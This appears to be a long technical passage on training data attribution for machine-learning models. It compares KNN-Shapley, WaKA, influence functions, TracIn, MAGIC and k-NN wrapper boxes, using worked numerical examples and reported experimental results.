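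It isn't clear how much the weights improve the scores. Jia and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted scores were close on photographs of dogs and fish, because the neighbours were all at similar distances in the embedding and so got similar weights. Wang, Mittal and Jia report that weighted scores separated good data from bad more reliably on their data sets. The two studies used different utilities and different data, so their results need not conflict.

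For regression, the total weight remained an obstacle until *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) showed how to group subsets by it. In the paper's example, four training points have weights 2, 1, 1 and 2 and values 6, 3, 8 and 4. The query's true value is 5, and k = 2. Four of the six possible pairs have a total weight of 3, and they predict 5, 6.67, 3.67 and 5.33. Each error is a whole number divided by 3, so the squared errors add up to (0 + 25 + 16 + 1)/9. Computing the Shapley value requires only such sums. Rounding the weights to a fixed number of levels keeps the number of groups small, and after sorting, the computation time grows in proportion to n. For 100,000 points, k = 5 and eight levels, the method took 8.5 seconds per query.

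Lyu and Peng also compared the exact scores with estimates from random sampling given the same computing time. They measured how closely the two rankings of the training points agreed, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders. With ten queries, the correlation fell from 0.93 for 150 training points to 0.34 for 100,000. With 100 queries it was higher, but only 0.64 for the largest set. Yet when they deliberately shifted some of the training values, sampling found the shifted ones just as well as the exact scores did. An exact ranking therefore matters if it determines how much people are paid, but much less if the developer only wants to find bad data.

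### Comparing whole distributions of losses

All of these scores are averages of a point's effect. WaKA, which Mesana and colleagues developed for k-NN, uses the whole distribution of losses. It counts how many of the k-NN models that could be built from every subset of the training data would have each possible loss on the query (0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1), then does the same for the subsets that leave out point i. It does this by counting combinations, without building the models. The score is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one into the other. In their experiments, Mesana and colleagues counted only among the 100 nearest points, and they report that this hardly changed the results.

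Over the full range of losses, the distance in this comparison is only the size of the change in average loss. Adding a point with the query's true label never raises a k-NN model's loss, and adding one with a wrong label never lowers it, so all the probability moves in one direction. The distance is therefore another average over subsets, one that weights every subset equally and ignores the sign of the change.

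The distributions become useful when only part of their range is counted. To choose points for deletion, Mesana and colleagues restored the sign and counted a helpful point's effect only on one side of a threshold. To choose points to add, they restricted the effect of harmful points in a similar way. These versions did better than KNN-Shapley on some unbalanced data sets. On Adult, a table of census records in which the smaller class makes up 24%, adding points in order of Shapley value, highest first, brought in mostly the larger class and gave worse results than adding points at random. Choosing points with WaKA kept the classes better balanced. However, the threshold also has to be chosen, and results varied more with that choice on some of the unbalanced data sets.

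Mesana and colleagues then asked whether valuable points are also the most exposed to a privacy attack. For each training point, they measured how often an attacker who sees the model's loss on that point could tell it was in the training set. They compared this with the point's average score over test queries and with its score when the point itself is the query.

A point's exposure rose with its score for its own prediction. Exposure followed the test scores less closely, and some of the points that most harmed accuracy were among the most exposed. A plausible reason is that a point surrounded by points with other labels is predicted correctly mainly because it is in the data, which makes its presence easy to detect, while its vote makes predictions for its neighbours worse. So paying people according to the value of their data would not compensate them for the privacy risk, and deleting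 low-value data would not leave only the exposed records.

Removing exposed points helped less than expected. Mesana and colleagues deleted the 10% of points that had the highest WaKA scores for their own predictions. The overall risk fell, but many remaining points were still easy to detect.

### What the fairness conditions cover

The four conditions are often called fairness properties, and they hold exactly for the k-NN utility. But they determine the scores only after someone has chosen the utility. For example, the farthest of the six points scores 0 under one reasonable utility and −0.167 under another. The conditions also don't discourage people from gaming the scores.

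Suppose each of the six points belongs to a different seller, and the owner of the nearest A submits a second copy. Under Jia and colleagues' utility, the correct label still gets two votes out of three, so the model is no better for this query. Each copy now scores 0.217, so that seller's total rises from 0.283 to 0.433, while the seller of the A at distance 3 drops from 0.283 to 0.217. If the players are sellers instead of single points, the two copies always arrive together, and their owner receives even more, 0.472.

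The gap is bigger when people use KNN-Shapley scores to judge some other model, which is their main use. In their work on weighted votes, Wang and colleagues define KNN-Shapley as a way to value data for any learning algorithm, using k-NN in place of the original algorithm. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) likewise describes a k-NN classifier as a proxy that performs comparably to the model of interest. People usually justify the substitution by pointing to similar accuracy. On embeddings of about a million photographs, Jia and colleagues measured 84% accuracy for k-NN with k = 5 and 82% for logistic regression, a classifier that fits a boundary between classes. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, the best k-NN model reached 83% and logistic regression 87%.

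Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a k-NN model's Shapley values approximate the network's, because a Shapley value depends on how the model would perform when trained on every subset of the data. Jia and colleagues suggest choosing k so that the k-NN model matches the accuracy of the network that supplied the embeddings. But this matches the two models on only one of the 2ⁿ subsets of n training points, the full set. Their accuracy could still differ on all the others, and even with the full set they could make mistakes on different queries.

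The Shapley conditions can fail when k-NN scores are used for another model, such as a network. The scores add up to the k-NN model's utility, which may differ from the network's. Two correctly labelled points among the k nearest always get equal scores, but in logistic regression a point near the boundary usually matters more than one deep inside its class. A point far from the query scores close to zero under k-NN, even if it strongly affects a fitted boundary.

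KNN-Shapley could still be a good estimate of another model's Shapley values, but only measurement can show whether it is. Jia and colleagues compared the k-NN scores with those for logistic regression on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, and found that they were correlated. That is encouraging, but Iris is tiny and logistic regression is much simpler than a neural network.

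## How influence functions attribute predictions, and the case for them

Unlike k-NN, a model with fitted parameters bases every prediction on parameters that all the training examples helped to set. An example can therefore change the prediction for a query it doesn't resemble, which is the main argument for influence functions. A list of neighbours can leave out the examples that mattered most to the model, and finding those examples requires working out how each one affects training.

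Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (10, 14) by least squares. The slope θ is 145/105, so the model predicts 1.381 for a query at x = 1. Without (10, 14), the slope would be 1 and the prediction would fall by 0.381. Without (1, 1), the prediction would rise by only 0.004, although that point has the same x as the query. A 1-NN model trained on the same three points predicts 1, and its prediction comes from (1, 1) alone, but attributing the line's prediction to that point alone would be badly wrong.

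### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s to estimate the effect of removing an example without refitting the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into wide use in machine learning. Koh and Liang start by giving one training example slightly more weight and asking how the best parameters change.

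The derivation uses gradients and a Hessian. The *gradient* of a loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training example i, and g_q is the gradient of the loss on the query. The *Hessian*, H, is the square table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It gives the rate at which each entry of that loss's gradient changes as each parameter changes, so it measures how sharply the loss curves.

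Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. If we add a small extra weight ε to example i, training minimises R(θ) + ε × (loss on i), and the best parameters move from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ.

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum. It was zero for R at θ̂, and the gradient of the new objective is zero at θ̂ + Δ.
2. For a small move, the gradient of R changes in proportion to the move, from zero to about HΔ. The extra example adds about εgᵢ. A further term contains both ε and Δ and is small enough to drop.
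3. So HΔ + εgᵢ ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹gᵢ.
4. A move of Δ changes the query's loss by about g_q · Δ, or −ε g_qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The result is

estimated leave-one-out effect of i = (1/n) × g_qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

As before, a positive number means the example helped. Replacing g_q with the gradient of the prediction explains the prediction instead of the loss.

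In the formula, the training gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change. The same pull moves the parameters less in directions where the loss on the other data curves sharply. The query gradient then measures how much the parameter change affects the query.

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid computing it in full. For each query, they compute H⁻¹g_q once, using an iterative method that needs only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. Scoring a training example then requires only its gradient and one dot product. They could also estimate H⁻¹g_q from a random sample of examples. On 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the estimate was accurate before they had processed all the images.

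### Where a first-order estimate falls short

With the loss defined as half the squared error, the line's Hessian is a single number, (1 + 4 + 100)/3 = 35. The far point lies 0.190 above the line, so its gradient is −10 × 0.190 = −1.90. The prediction at x = 1 has gradient 1. The estimated change from removing the far point is therefore (1/3) × (−1.90)/35 = −0.018.

| Point | Height above the line | Actual change in prediction on removal | First-order estimate |
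|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.381 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| (2, 2) | −0.762 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| (10, 14) | +0.190 | −0.381 | −0.018 |

The formula ranks the three points correctly and is nearly exact for two of them, but its estimate for the far point is too small by a factor of 21. This is because the Hessian still includes the far point, which supplies 100 of the 105 units of curvature that hold the slope in place. Removing the point leaves only 5, and 105/5 = 21. Statisticians say such a point has high *leverage*. Here the leverage is 100/105, and the exact change is the estimate divided by one minus the leverage. The far point also pulls the line so close to itself that its error is the smallest of the three, so a search for badly fitted points would miss it.

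In least squares with linearly independent features, the leverages of the training points add up to the number of parameters. A one-parameter model of a million points therefore has an average leverage of one in a million, and the influence estimate is very accurate for nearly all of them. This argument doesn't apply to neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples.

Removing many examples at once causes similar trouble because the parameters can move a long way. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added the second-order term of the expansion, which in linear models brought the estimates for groups closer to the results of refitting.

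### Dogs that help to recognise a fish

Koh and Liang checked the formula by retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, they removed each of the 500 highest-scoring examples in turn, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 highest-scoring examples.

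Their best-known comparison used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They compared Inception v3, a pretrained image network with only its last layer retrained on these photographs, with a support vector machine that measured similarity between raw pixels. For a query photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly, the support vector machine behaved much like a soft version of nearest neighbours. Distant images had almost no influence, nearby fish mostly helped, and nearby dogs mostly hurt. In the Inception model, both dogs and fish could help or hurt, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like the query.

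k-NN could not return those dog images as helpful for a fish query under any distance metric, because a neighbour with a different label from the query never lowers the query's loss. In a fitted model, however, training on a particular image labelled as a dog can move the decision boundary in a way that makes a fish easier to recognise.

Influence scores can also expose a problem in the data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, of whom three were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who were not, so three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. They picked one of these at random and scored every training patient. The four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence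 as anyone else, and the only one who had not been readmitted had a strongly helpful score. The model's coefficients did not reveal the fault, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the child indicator. Koh and Liang did not test nearest neighbours here. A k-NN search would have found the four children only if its distance gave the child indicator enough weight.

### A neighbour search with error weights

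For the last layer of a network, the influence formula turns out to contain a neighbour search. Take a classifier with two classes, coded 0 and 1. Its last layer multiplies the embedding h by a list of weights and converts the result into a probability p. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to those weights is (p − y)h, the prediction error times the embedding. Writing e for the error p − y, the product of two gradients is

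g_q · gᵢ = e_q × eᵢ × (h_q · hᵢ)

The last factor measures how similar the two embeddings are. If all embeddings have the same length, the training example with the largest dot product is also the nearest neighbour. With more than two classes, each error is a list of numbers, and the formula uses the dot product of the two lists.

The errors can outweigh the similarity. Suppose the network gives the misread film review a probability of 0.3 of being favourable, so e_q = −0.7. One training review has a similarity of 0.9, and the network correctly gives it a probability of 0.98 of being favourable, so its error is −0.02 and the product is 0.013. Another has a similarity of only 0.3, but an annotator marked it unfavourable and the network gives it a probability of 0.8 of being favourable. Its error is 0.8 and its product is −0.168, which is thirteen times as large in magnitude and negative, meaning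 that the review is harmful to the prediction. The gradient product therefore ranks this review first by magnitude, despite its doubtful label, while a neighbour search ranks it below the well-fitted one.

Putting the inverse Hessian back gives e_q × eᵢ × h_qᵀH⁻¹hᵢ, divided by n. The inverse Hessian rescales similarity by stretching the directions in which the training embeddings vary little, because the other examples constrain the model's weights less there. The formula also explains how training on a dog can help the model classify a fish. Their errors have opposite signs, so the dog helps when their rescaled similarity is negative.

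Koh and Liang tested whether influence functions need both the training errors and the inverse Hessian, using logistic regression on images of the digits 1 and 7. Dropping either term changed the scores. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training 7 appears to help the prediction on a query 7, whereas the full calculation shows that many of them hurt it.

The same structure extends beyond the last layer. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, show that several popular attribution methods score a training example by multiplying its weight, which is the same for every query, by its similarity to the query. For influence functions, the weight comes from the training error, and the similarity compares gradients of the network's output with respect to all its parameters. Software for finding neighbours can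 therefore also find influential examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* describes recent systems that compress gradients into short vectors and search them in a vector database.

Tsai and colleagues also measured what using only the last layer leaves out. They gave each method the same error weights, removed the training examples it ranked as most harmful to a query, retrained, and recorded how much the query's score rose. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the average rise was 2.26 with embedding similarity from the last layer and 3.26 with gradients from all layers. On handwritten digits, the two methods were about equal. These were three-layer networks trained on two classes at a time, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger networks. But the gap suggests that some of what a network learned from an example never appears in its final embedding.

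### Gradient similarity and TracIn

Dropping the inverse Hessian leaves *gradient similarity*, which ranks training examples by how closely their gradients align with the query's. This saves a lot of computation and has its own justification. If training takes a small step on example i with learning rate η, the parameters move by −ηgᵢ, so the query's loss falls by about η g_q · gᵢ. TracIn, proposed by Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, adds up these amounts over training. In practice, it uses a few saved copies of the network instead of every step.

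Using only the finished network can understate an example's influence. Once the network fits an example well, the example's error and gradient are close to zero, even if the network learned a lot from it early on. On all four data sets that Tsai and colleagues tested, adding up the errors during training did better than taking them at the end.

TracIn, however, does not measure the effect of removing a training point, as a two-step training run shows. Suppose the model y = θx starts at θ = 0 and trains with a learning rate of 0.1, once on (1, 1) and then once on (2, 2). The slope goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.46. For a query at x = 1, TracIn credits the two points with 0.1 and 0.36, which add up to the prediction. But if we skip (1, 1), the step on (2, 2) raises the slope by 0.4 instead of 0.36, so removing (1, 1) lowers the prediction by only 0.06. TracIn's credits are useful for describing what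 happened during the run, but a developer who plans to delete data needs to know how much the prediction would change without it.

### The same outliers for every query

The error weight eᵢ does not depend on the query, so an example that the model fits very badly gets a large score for almost every query. The developer may then see the same few odd reviews whichever prediction they examine. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that the examples influence functions return tend to be atypical or misclassified, and otherwise unrelated to the query.

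Its remedy is to measure an example's influence on the query relative to its influence on the model as a whole. One form divides the score by √(gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ), which is large for an example that strongly affects the parameters. The examples that still rank highest are more specific to the query and look more like explanations.

In a model with a single output, the division also affects more than the outliers. The training error appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its size cancels and only its sign is left. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out that the size of the score then no longer depends on the training label. The rest of the score is a similarity between the example and the query, measured in the rescaled space. The division therefore brings influence functions much closer to nearest neighbours.

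It also removes information that someone deleting data would want. On the three-point line, dividing by √(gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ) gives all three points scores of the same size, so the far point no longer stands out. *RelatIF* does not claim that relative scores are better for every purpose, and suggests that someone with bad examples in the data may want to see both lists. It leaves open whether users find the new examples more helpful, which would take a large user study to settle.

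### Fragility in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested how much this matters by comparing influence scores with the results of retraining.

The first experiments used Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, for which the Hessian could be computed exactly. For a very small network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the influence scores and the retraining results had a rank correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the correlation was 0.51. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

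The next table gives their rank correlations for larger image networks trained with weight decay. Each correlation covers the 40 highest-scoring training examples for a single query, the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
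| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Deeper networks did worse, but less consistently than the table suggests. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet18 had higher correlations without weight decay than with it. The correlation also varied with the query, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images for a small network on digits. With so few queries per network, the individual figures are uncertain, but together they seem to offer little support for influence functions.

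On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, both correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were themselves in doubt. Basu and colleagues measured the effect of deleting an image by removing it and training the finished network for two more passes over the data. When they continued training without removing anything, the loss on one of the two queries fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) addresses this kind of problem by re-examining the measures and procedures that researchers use to validate the scores.

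### What the estimates measure instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that influence scores often disagree with retraining and ask where the disagreement comes from. They divide it into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, but the formula describes a small move away from the finished network. A network has many good solutions, and the two starting points can lead to different ones.
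- Researchers add a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that they can invert it. This *damping* has the same effect as a penalty on moving far from the current parameters.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. A retrained network may therefore change mainly because it trained for longer.
- The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
- The iterative method computes H⁻¹g_q only approximately.

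In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement. For most networks, straight-line extrapolation and the approximate inverse together contributed at most a tenth as much. They conclude that influence functions fairly accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

That question concerns the *proximal Bregman response function*. Instead of retraining, one starts from the finished network and looks for parameters that raise the loss on example i, subject to two penalties. The first grows as the parameters move away from their current values, and the second as the network's outputs on the training data move away from its current outputs. The second penalty uses the *Bregman divergence*, which is the gap between the loss at the new output and the loss predicted by a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For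 squared error, this is proportional to the squared difference between the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that both penalties are zero at the trained parameters and never negative. The finished network therefore minimises the new objective before the term for example i is added, even if training stopped early.

The usual calculation for this version replaces H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, so it never has negative curvature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this form for language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the formula gives the exact influence for the new objective and only looks like an approximation when compared with retraining. If λ is very large,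 λI is much larger than G, and the ranking becomes the same as that of gradient similarity. The damping constant λ therefore determines how much the other training data affects the scores, and the developer usually chooses it.

This reply explains the ImageNet results well, since the extra training there had a larger effect than the deletions. It explains the Iris results less well, because Basu and colleagues trained those networks to convergence, restarted from the finished parameters and used the exact Hessian, and the correlation still fell as the networks got wider. They blame the straight-line extrapolation. The network has more than enough parameters to fit the 150 flowers, so many examples may have high leverage, like the far point on the three-point line, where extrapolation is the only source of error.

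Even where the reply succeeds, it only justifies the score as an explanation of the finished network. The score shows how that network would change if it had to fit one review less well, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the developer deleted the review and trained again.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, is designed to make that forecast. It drops the assumption that training has found a minimum and treats the entire training run as a function that takes the weights of the training examples and returns the query's loss. Because each step of the run is smooth, the chain rule gives the derivative of that loss with respect to each example's weight.

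Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the data order, train the network, and then go through the training steps in reverse. At each step, they know how sensitive the query's loss is to the parameters just after that step. From this they calculate how the loss would respond to the weight of each example in that step's batch, and add the result to the example's score. They then calculate how sensitive the loss is to the parameters just before the step, and move back to the previous step.

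The two-step run shows how this differs from TracIn. Increasing the weight of (2, 2) raises the final slope by 0.36 per unit of weight, so (2, 2) scores 0.36. The second step also multiplies any change in its starting slope by 0.6. The first step moved the slope by 0.1, so (1, 1) scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is exactly how much removing it lowers the final slope.

Going backwards requires the parameters from every step, and storing them all would take far too much memory. Ilyas and Engstrom save a few and recompute the others as needed. For a run of T steps, this takes about T + T log T steps of training and enough memory for about log T copies of the network's state. In practice, attributing one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. For a small network on CIFAR-10, that was about 15 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. TRAK, which compares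 compressed gradients, and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian, took 20 to 100 times as long for a single query.

The comparison reverses when there are many queries, because MAGIC has to repeat the backward pass for each one, while the compute needed for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant. With MAGIC, a developer with 500 misread reviews would need the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

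MAGIC also needs training to be *smooth*, meaning a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those steps.

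The derivative is exact, but the forecast extends it in a straight line. Ilyas and Engstrom find that the forecasts agree almost perfectly with retraining when they delete 1% of the data at random, and less well as they delete more. Deleting a single example with enough leverage would also make the forecast less accurate. If we trained the three-point line to convergence and applied MAGIC to it, the far point would again score 0.018.

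## Whether neighbours in a network's embedding explain the network

Influence functions estimate how training shaped a particular network, and for deep networks the estimates can be poor. Running k-NN on the network's embeddings gives exact attributions, but for a different model. The network classifies the misread film review by multiplying the review's embedding by the final layer's weights, whereas the k-NN model ignores that layer and compares the embedding with those of stored examples. If the review's five nearest neighbours are all hostile, they fully explain why the k-NN model calls it unfavourable. They explain the network's mistake only if the two models reach their predictions in similar ways, which needs separate evidence.

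A developer can also sidestep the dispute by putting the k-NN model into service, so that its predictions are the ones that need explaining.

### From Deep k-NN to a replaced final layer

Papernot and McDaniel proposed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors in 2018. The method stores the vectors a trained network produces at every layer for its training examples. For a new input, it finds the nearest training examples at each layer and counts, for each possible label, how many of them have a different label. It then compares each count with the counts for held-out examples whose true labels are known. If 12 of 100 held-out examples have at least as many conflicting neighbours, the label gets a credibility of 0.12. The method predicts the label with the highest credibility.

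Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber applied this method to text in 2018, but to explain the input rather than the training data. They scored each word by deleting it and measuring how far the neighbours' support for the prediction fell. In 2020, Rajani and colleagues came closer to training data attribution. They took neighbours from the embeddings of language models trained to compare sentences, and used them to look for the training examples behind a prediction, including mislabelled ones. When the network had low confidence, their system took its prediction from the neighbours instead. The neighbours therefore faithfully explain the low-confidence predictions, but for the rest they only show which training examples are near the query.

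In their work on wrapper boxes, Su and colleagues train the whole network on the task as usual, then replace its final classifier with k-NN for every prediction. They run k-NN on the training examples' stored embeddings from the layer just before the classifier, with k = 5, equal votes and straight-line distance.

They tested this on two tasks. ToxiGen consists of statements that the language model GPT-3 generated and people rated for toxicity, with 6,980 for training and 940 for testing. In e-SNLI, a model classifies pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It has about 549,000 training pairs and 9,824 test pairs. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent and the change, in percentage points, when k-NN replaced the final layer.

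| Network | ToxiGen accuracy | Change with k-NN | e-SNLI accuracy | Change with k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.85 | +0.74 | 90.28 | +0.11 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.77 | +0.96 | 91.75 | −0.77 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.38 | 0.00 | 90.85 | −0.62 |

The largest loss in accuracy, 0.77 points, amounts to about 76 of the 9,824 test pairs. None of the six changes was statistically significant at the 5% level, although that loss came close. These networks are modest by current standards, but the result is encouraging for anyone willing to deploy k-NN, since its readable votes reduced accuracy very little.

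### Equal accuracy with different predictions

Su and colleagues say that the wrapper is not meant to approximate the network, and they don't claim that the table shows k-NN reproducing what the network does. Su, Li and Lease (2023) wrote in *Interpretable by Design*, an earlier version of the work, that the two models' predictions "often differ". The final version softens this to "can differ" and reports no agreement rate.

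The published figures put limits on how often the network and k-NN disagreed. ToxiGen has only 940 test statements, so the percentages for accuracy, precision (the share of flagged statements that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic statements that a model flags) can be converted back into counts. With Flan-T5, both models got exactly 765 statements right. But the network flagged 243 statements as toxic and k-NN flagged 251, so they must have disagreed on at least eight.

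With DeBERTa, the network flagged 298 statements and k-NN flagged 257. k-NN missed 16 more toxic statements than the network and wrongly flagged 25 fewer harmless ones, so the two models disagreed on at least 41 statements. They disagreed on at most 315, which would mean they had no errors in common. Their agreement rate is therefore between 66% and 96%, and presumably near the top of that range because both models use the same embedding.

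Even if k-NN usually agrees with the network, it may disagree on the predictions that a developer most wants to investigate. The DeBERTa network made 162 errors. In at least 25 of them (15%), the network flagged a harmless statement and k-NN did not. The neighbours voted for the correct label in those cases, so they can't explain why the network got it wrong.

Su and colleagues' significance test treated the two models' results as separate samples, so it didn't require counting the statements on which only one model was correct. A paired test would have used that count, which in a two-class task is the number of disagreements. A developer who has both models can measure how often the models agree by running them on the same held-out data, and should do so before using neighbours to explain the network.

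High k-NN accuracy shows that the embedding contains enough information to predict the label, but not that the network uses that information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same limitation in *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors. A probe can be perfectly accurate at detecting something that the network never uses. The limitation is smaller for k-NN on the last embedding, because the network's final layer does use that vector, but it may use it quite differently from a distance calculation.

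The accuracy figures are also weak evidence that the individual neighbours matter. Su and colleagues tried a much cruder wrapper, which sorts the training embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes and gives each query the label of the nearest cluster centre. On ToxiGen, its accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of each of the three networks. With DeBERTa, one cluster held 5,154 harmless statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other held 1,671 toxic and 129 harmless. When training has separated the classes this well, almost any five examples from the right cluster would give the same vote, so a k-NN model can be accurate regardless of which ones it uses.

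Su and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no rules. On ToxiGen, the closest training example was often the same for k-NN, the decision tree and the cluster-based model, although the three make predictions by different rules. Su and colleagues acknowledge that showing only this example does not faithfully explain any of the models.

### The flip-set comparison

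Su and colleagues compared k-NN with two other methods for finding flip sets, the groups of training examples whose removal changes a prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace published both methods in 2023 for logistic regression. The fast one uses influence functions to estimate how much the predicted probability would change, and returns a set only if the estimated change passes a threshold. The slow one starts with the whole training set as its candidate and tries to shrink it. All the classifiers used the DeBERTa embeddings.

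| Method | ToxiGen: correct sets | Median size | e-SNLI: correct sets | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, nearest first | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Logistic regression, fast | 27.13% | 51 | 0.39% | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, slow | 26.49% | 33 | 0.11% | 2 |

The percentages are shares of all test inputs. The two methods' scores aren't directly comparable, although k-NN's is far higher. The k-NN procedure scores 100% because it deletes examples and retakes the vote until the prediction changes, so every set it returns is correct by construction. It fails only if the data contain too few examples with another label. Unlike the k-NN score, the influence method's score partly measures how well the method forecasts what a refitted model will do.

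On ToxiGen, the forecasts were very good. The fast method proposed a set for 258 of the 940 statements (27.45%), and 255 of those sets worked. Its score is low because it returned nothing for the other 682. Su and colleagues suspect that the cause is imbalanced data, with three harmless statements for each toxic one. When they reran the method on the five data sets from the original work, it found correct sets for 89.5% of tweets and 64.1% of film reviews, but for only 7.5% of essays in a data set where one label covered 90% of the data. The threshold also matters, and Su and colleagues kept it at 0.5 for ToxiGen, whereas Yang, Jain and Wallace had lowered it to 0.25 for one unbalanced data set.

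On e-SNLI, the fast method proposed sets for about 90% of inputs, but almost none worked. The method was designed for two classes, and e-SNLI has three. A two-class prediction changes when its probability falls below one half, but with three classes the leading label can fall from 0.6 to 0.45 and still be ahead of rivals at 0.3 and 0.25. Su and colleagues agree that the threshold probably makes little sense here, so the 0.39% result shouldn't count as evidence about influence functions in general.

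The median sizes are also hard to compare, because they cover only the inputs for which a method succeeded. The median of 76,446.5 comes from about 38 test pairs, and the 51 for ToxiGen may come from the statements that were easiest to flip. A fairer test would rank the examples by influence, delete them in that order, and refit the logistic regression until the prediction changed. Su and colleagues note that their general procedure could in theory use such a ranking. Deletion could then continue until the prediction changed for both classifiers, which would make the sizes of their flip sets comparable.

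With two classes and k = 5, a k-NN flip set of 211 means that the third-nearest example with the other label has rank 216. So for a typical ToxiGen statement, 213 of the nearest 216 training examples have the predicted label. The five that vote explain the k-NN prediction exactly, but more than 200 others nearby have the same label and could replace them without changing the prediction.

### An embedding that keeps what it learned

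The strongest objection to the flip-set result is that Su and colleagues trained DeBERTa on all the training data and kept its embeddings fixed when they removed examples. They had nothing to refit for k-NN, which took under a second per query. They refit the logistic regressions, decision trees and clusters after deletions, but on the same embeddings. Retraining DeBERTa each time would have taken far too much computation, and they list the fixed embeddings as a limitation.

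The deleted examples therefore still influence every prediction through the embedding, and this influence can be large. Suppose, for example, that a network learns only two weights, one for whether a film review opens with a complaint and one for whether it ends with praise. As a crude stand-in for training, let each weight be the difference in how often its feature appears in the two classes.

| Review | Opens with a complaint | Ends with praise | Label |
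|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | favourable |
| 2 | no | no | favourable |
| 3 | yes | no | unfavourable |
| 4 | yes | no | unfavourable |
| 5 | no | no | unfavourable |

Two of the three unfavourable reviews open with a complaint and neither favourable one does, so the complaint has a weight of 2/3. One of the two favourable reviews ends with praise and no unfavourable one does, so praise has a weight of 1/2. The query is a favourable review that opens with a complaint and ends with praise. It differs from review 1 only in its complaint, a distance of 2/3, and from reviews 3 and 4, both unfavourable, only in its praise, a distance of 1/2. With k = 1, the model therefore wrongly predicts unfavourable.

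Review 2 differs from the query in both features and lies 0.83 away. If the developer deletes it from the store, the prediction stays the same, so its leave-one-out effect is zero. But every remaining favourable review ends with praise, so if the developer also relearns the weights, the weight of praise rises to 1. Reviews 3 and 4 move out to a distance of 1, review 1 becomes the nearest neighbour, and the prediction changes to favourable. With a fixed embedding, no list of neighbours or flip set would have pointed to review 2.

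Real embeddings are trained on many more examples, so deleting one will usually move them less. But a flip set of 211 examples is 3% of the ToxiGen training data, and removing that many from one neighbourhood could shift that neighbourhood noticeably. Retraining tests can measure this effect.

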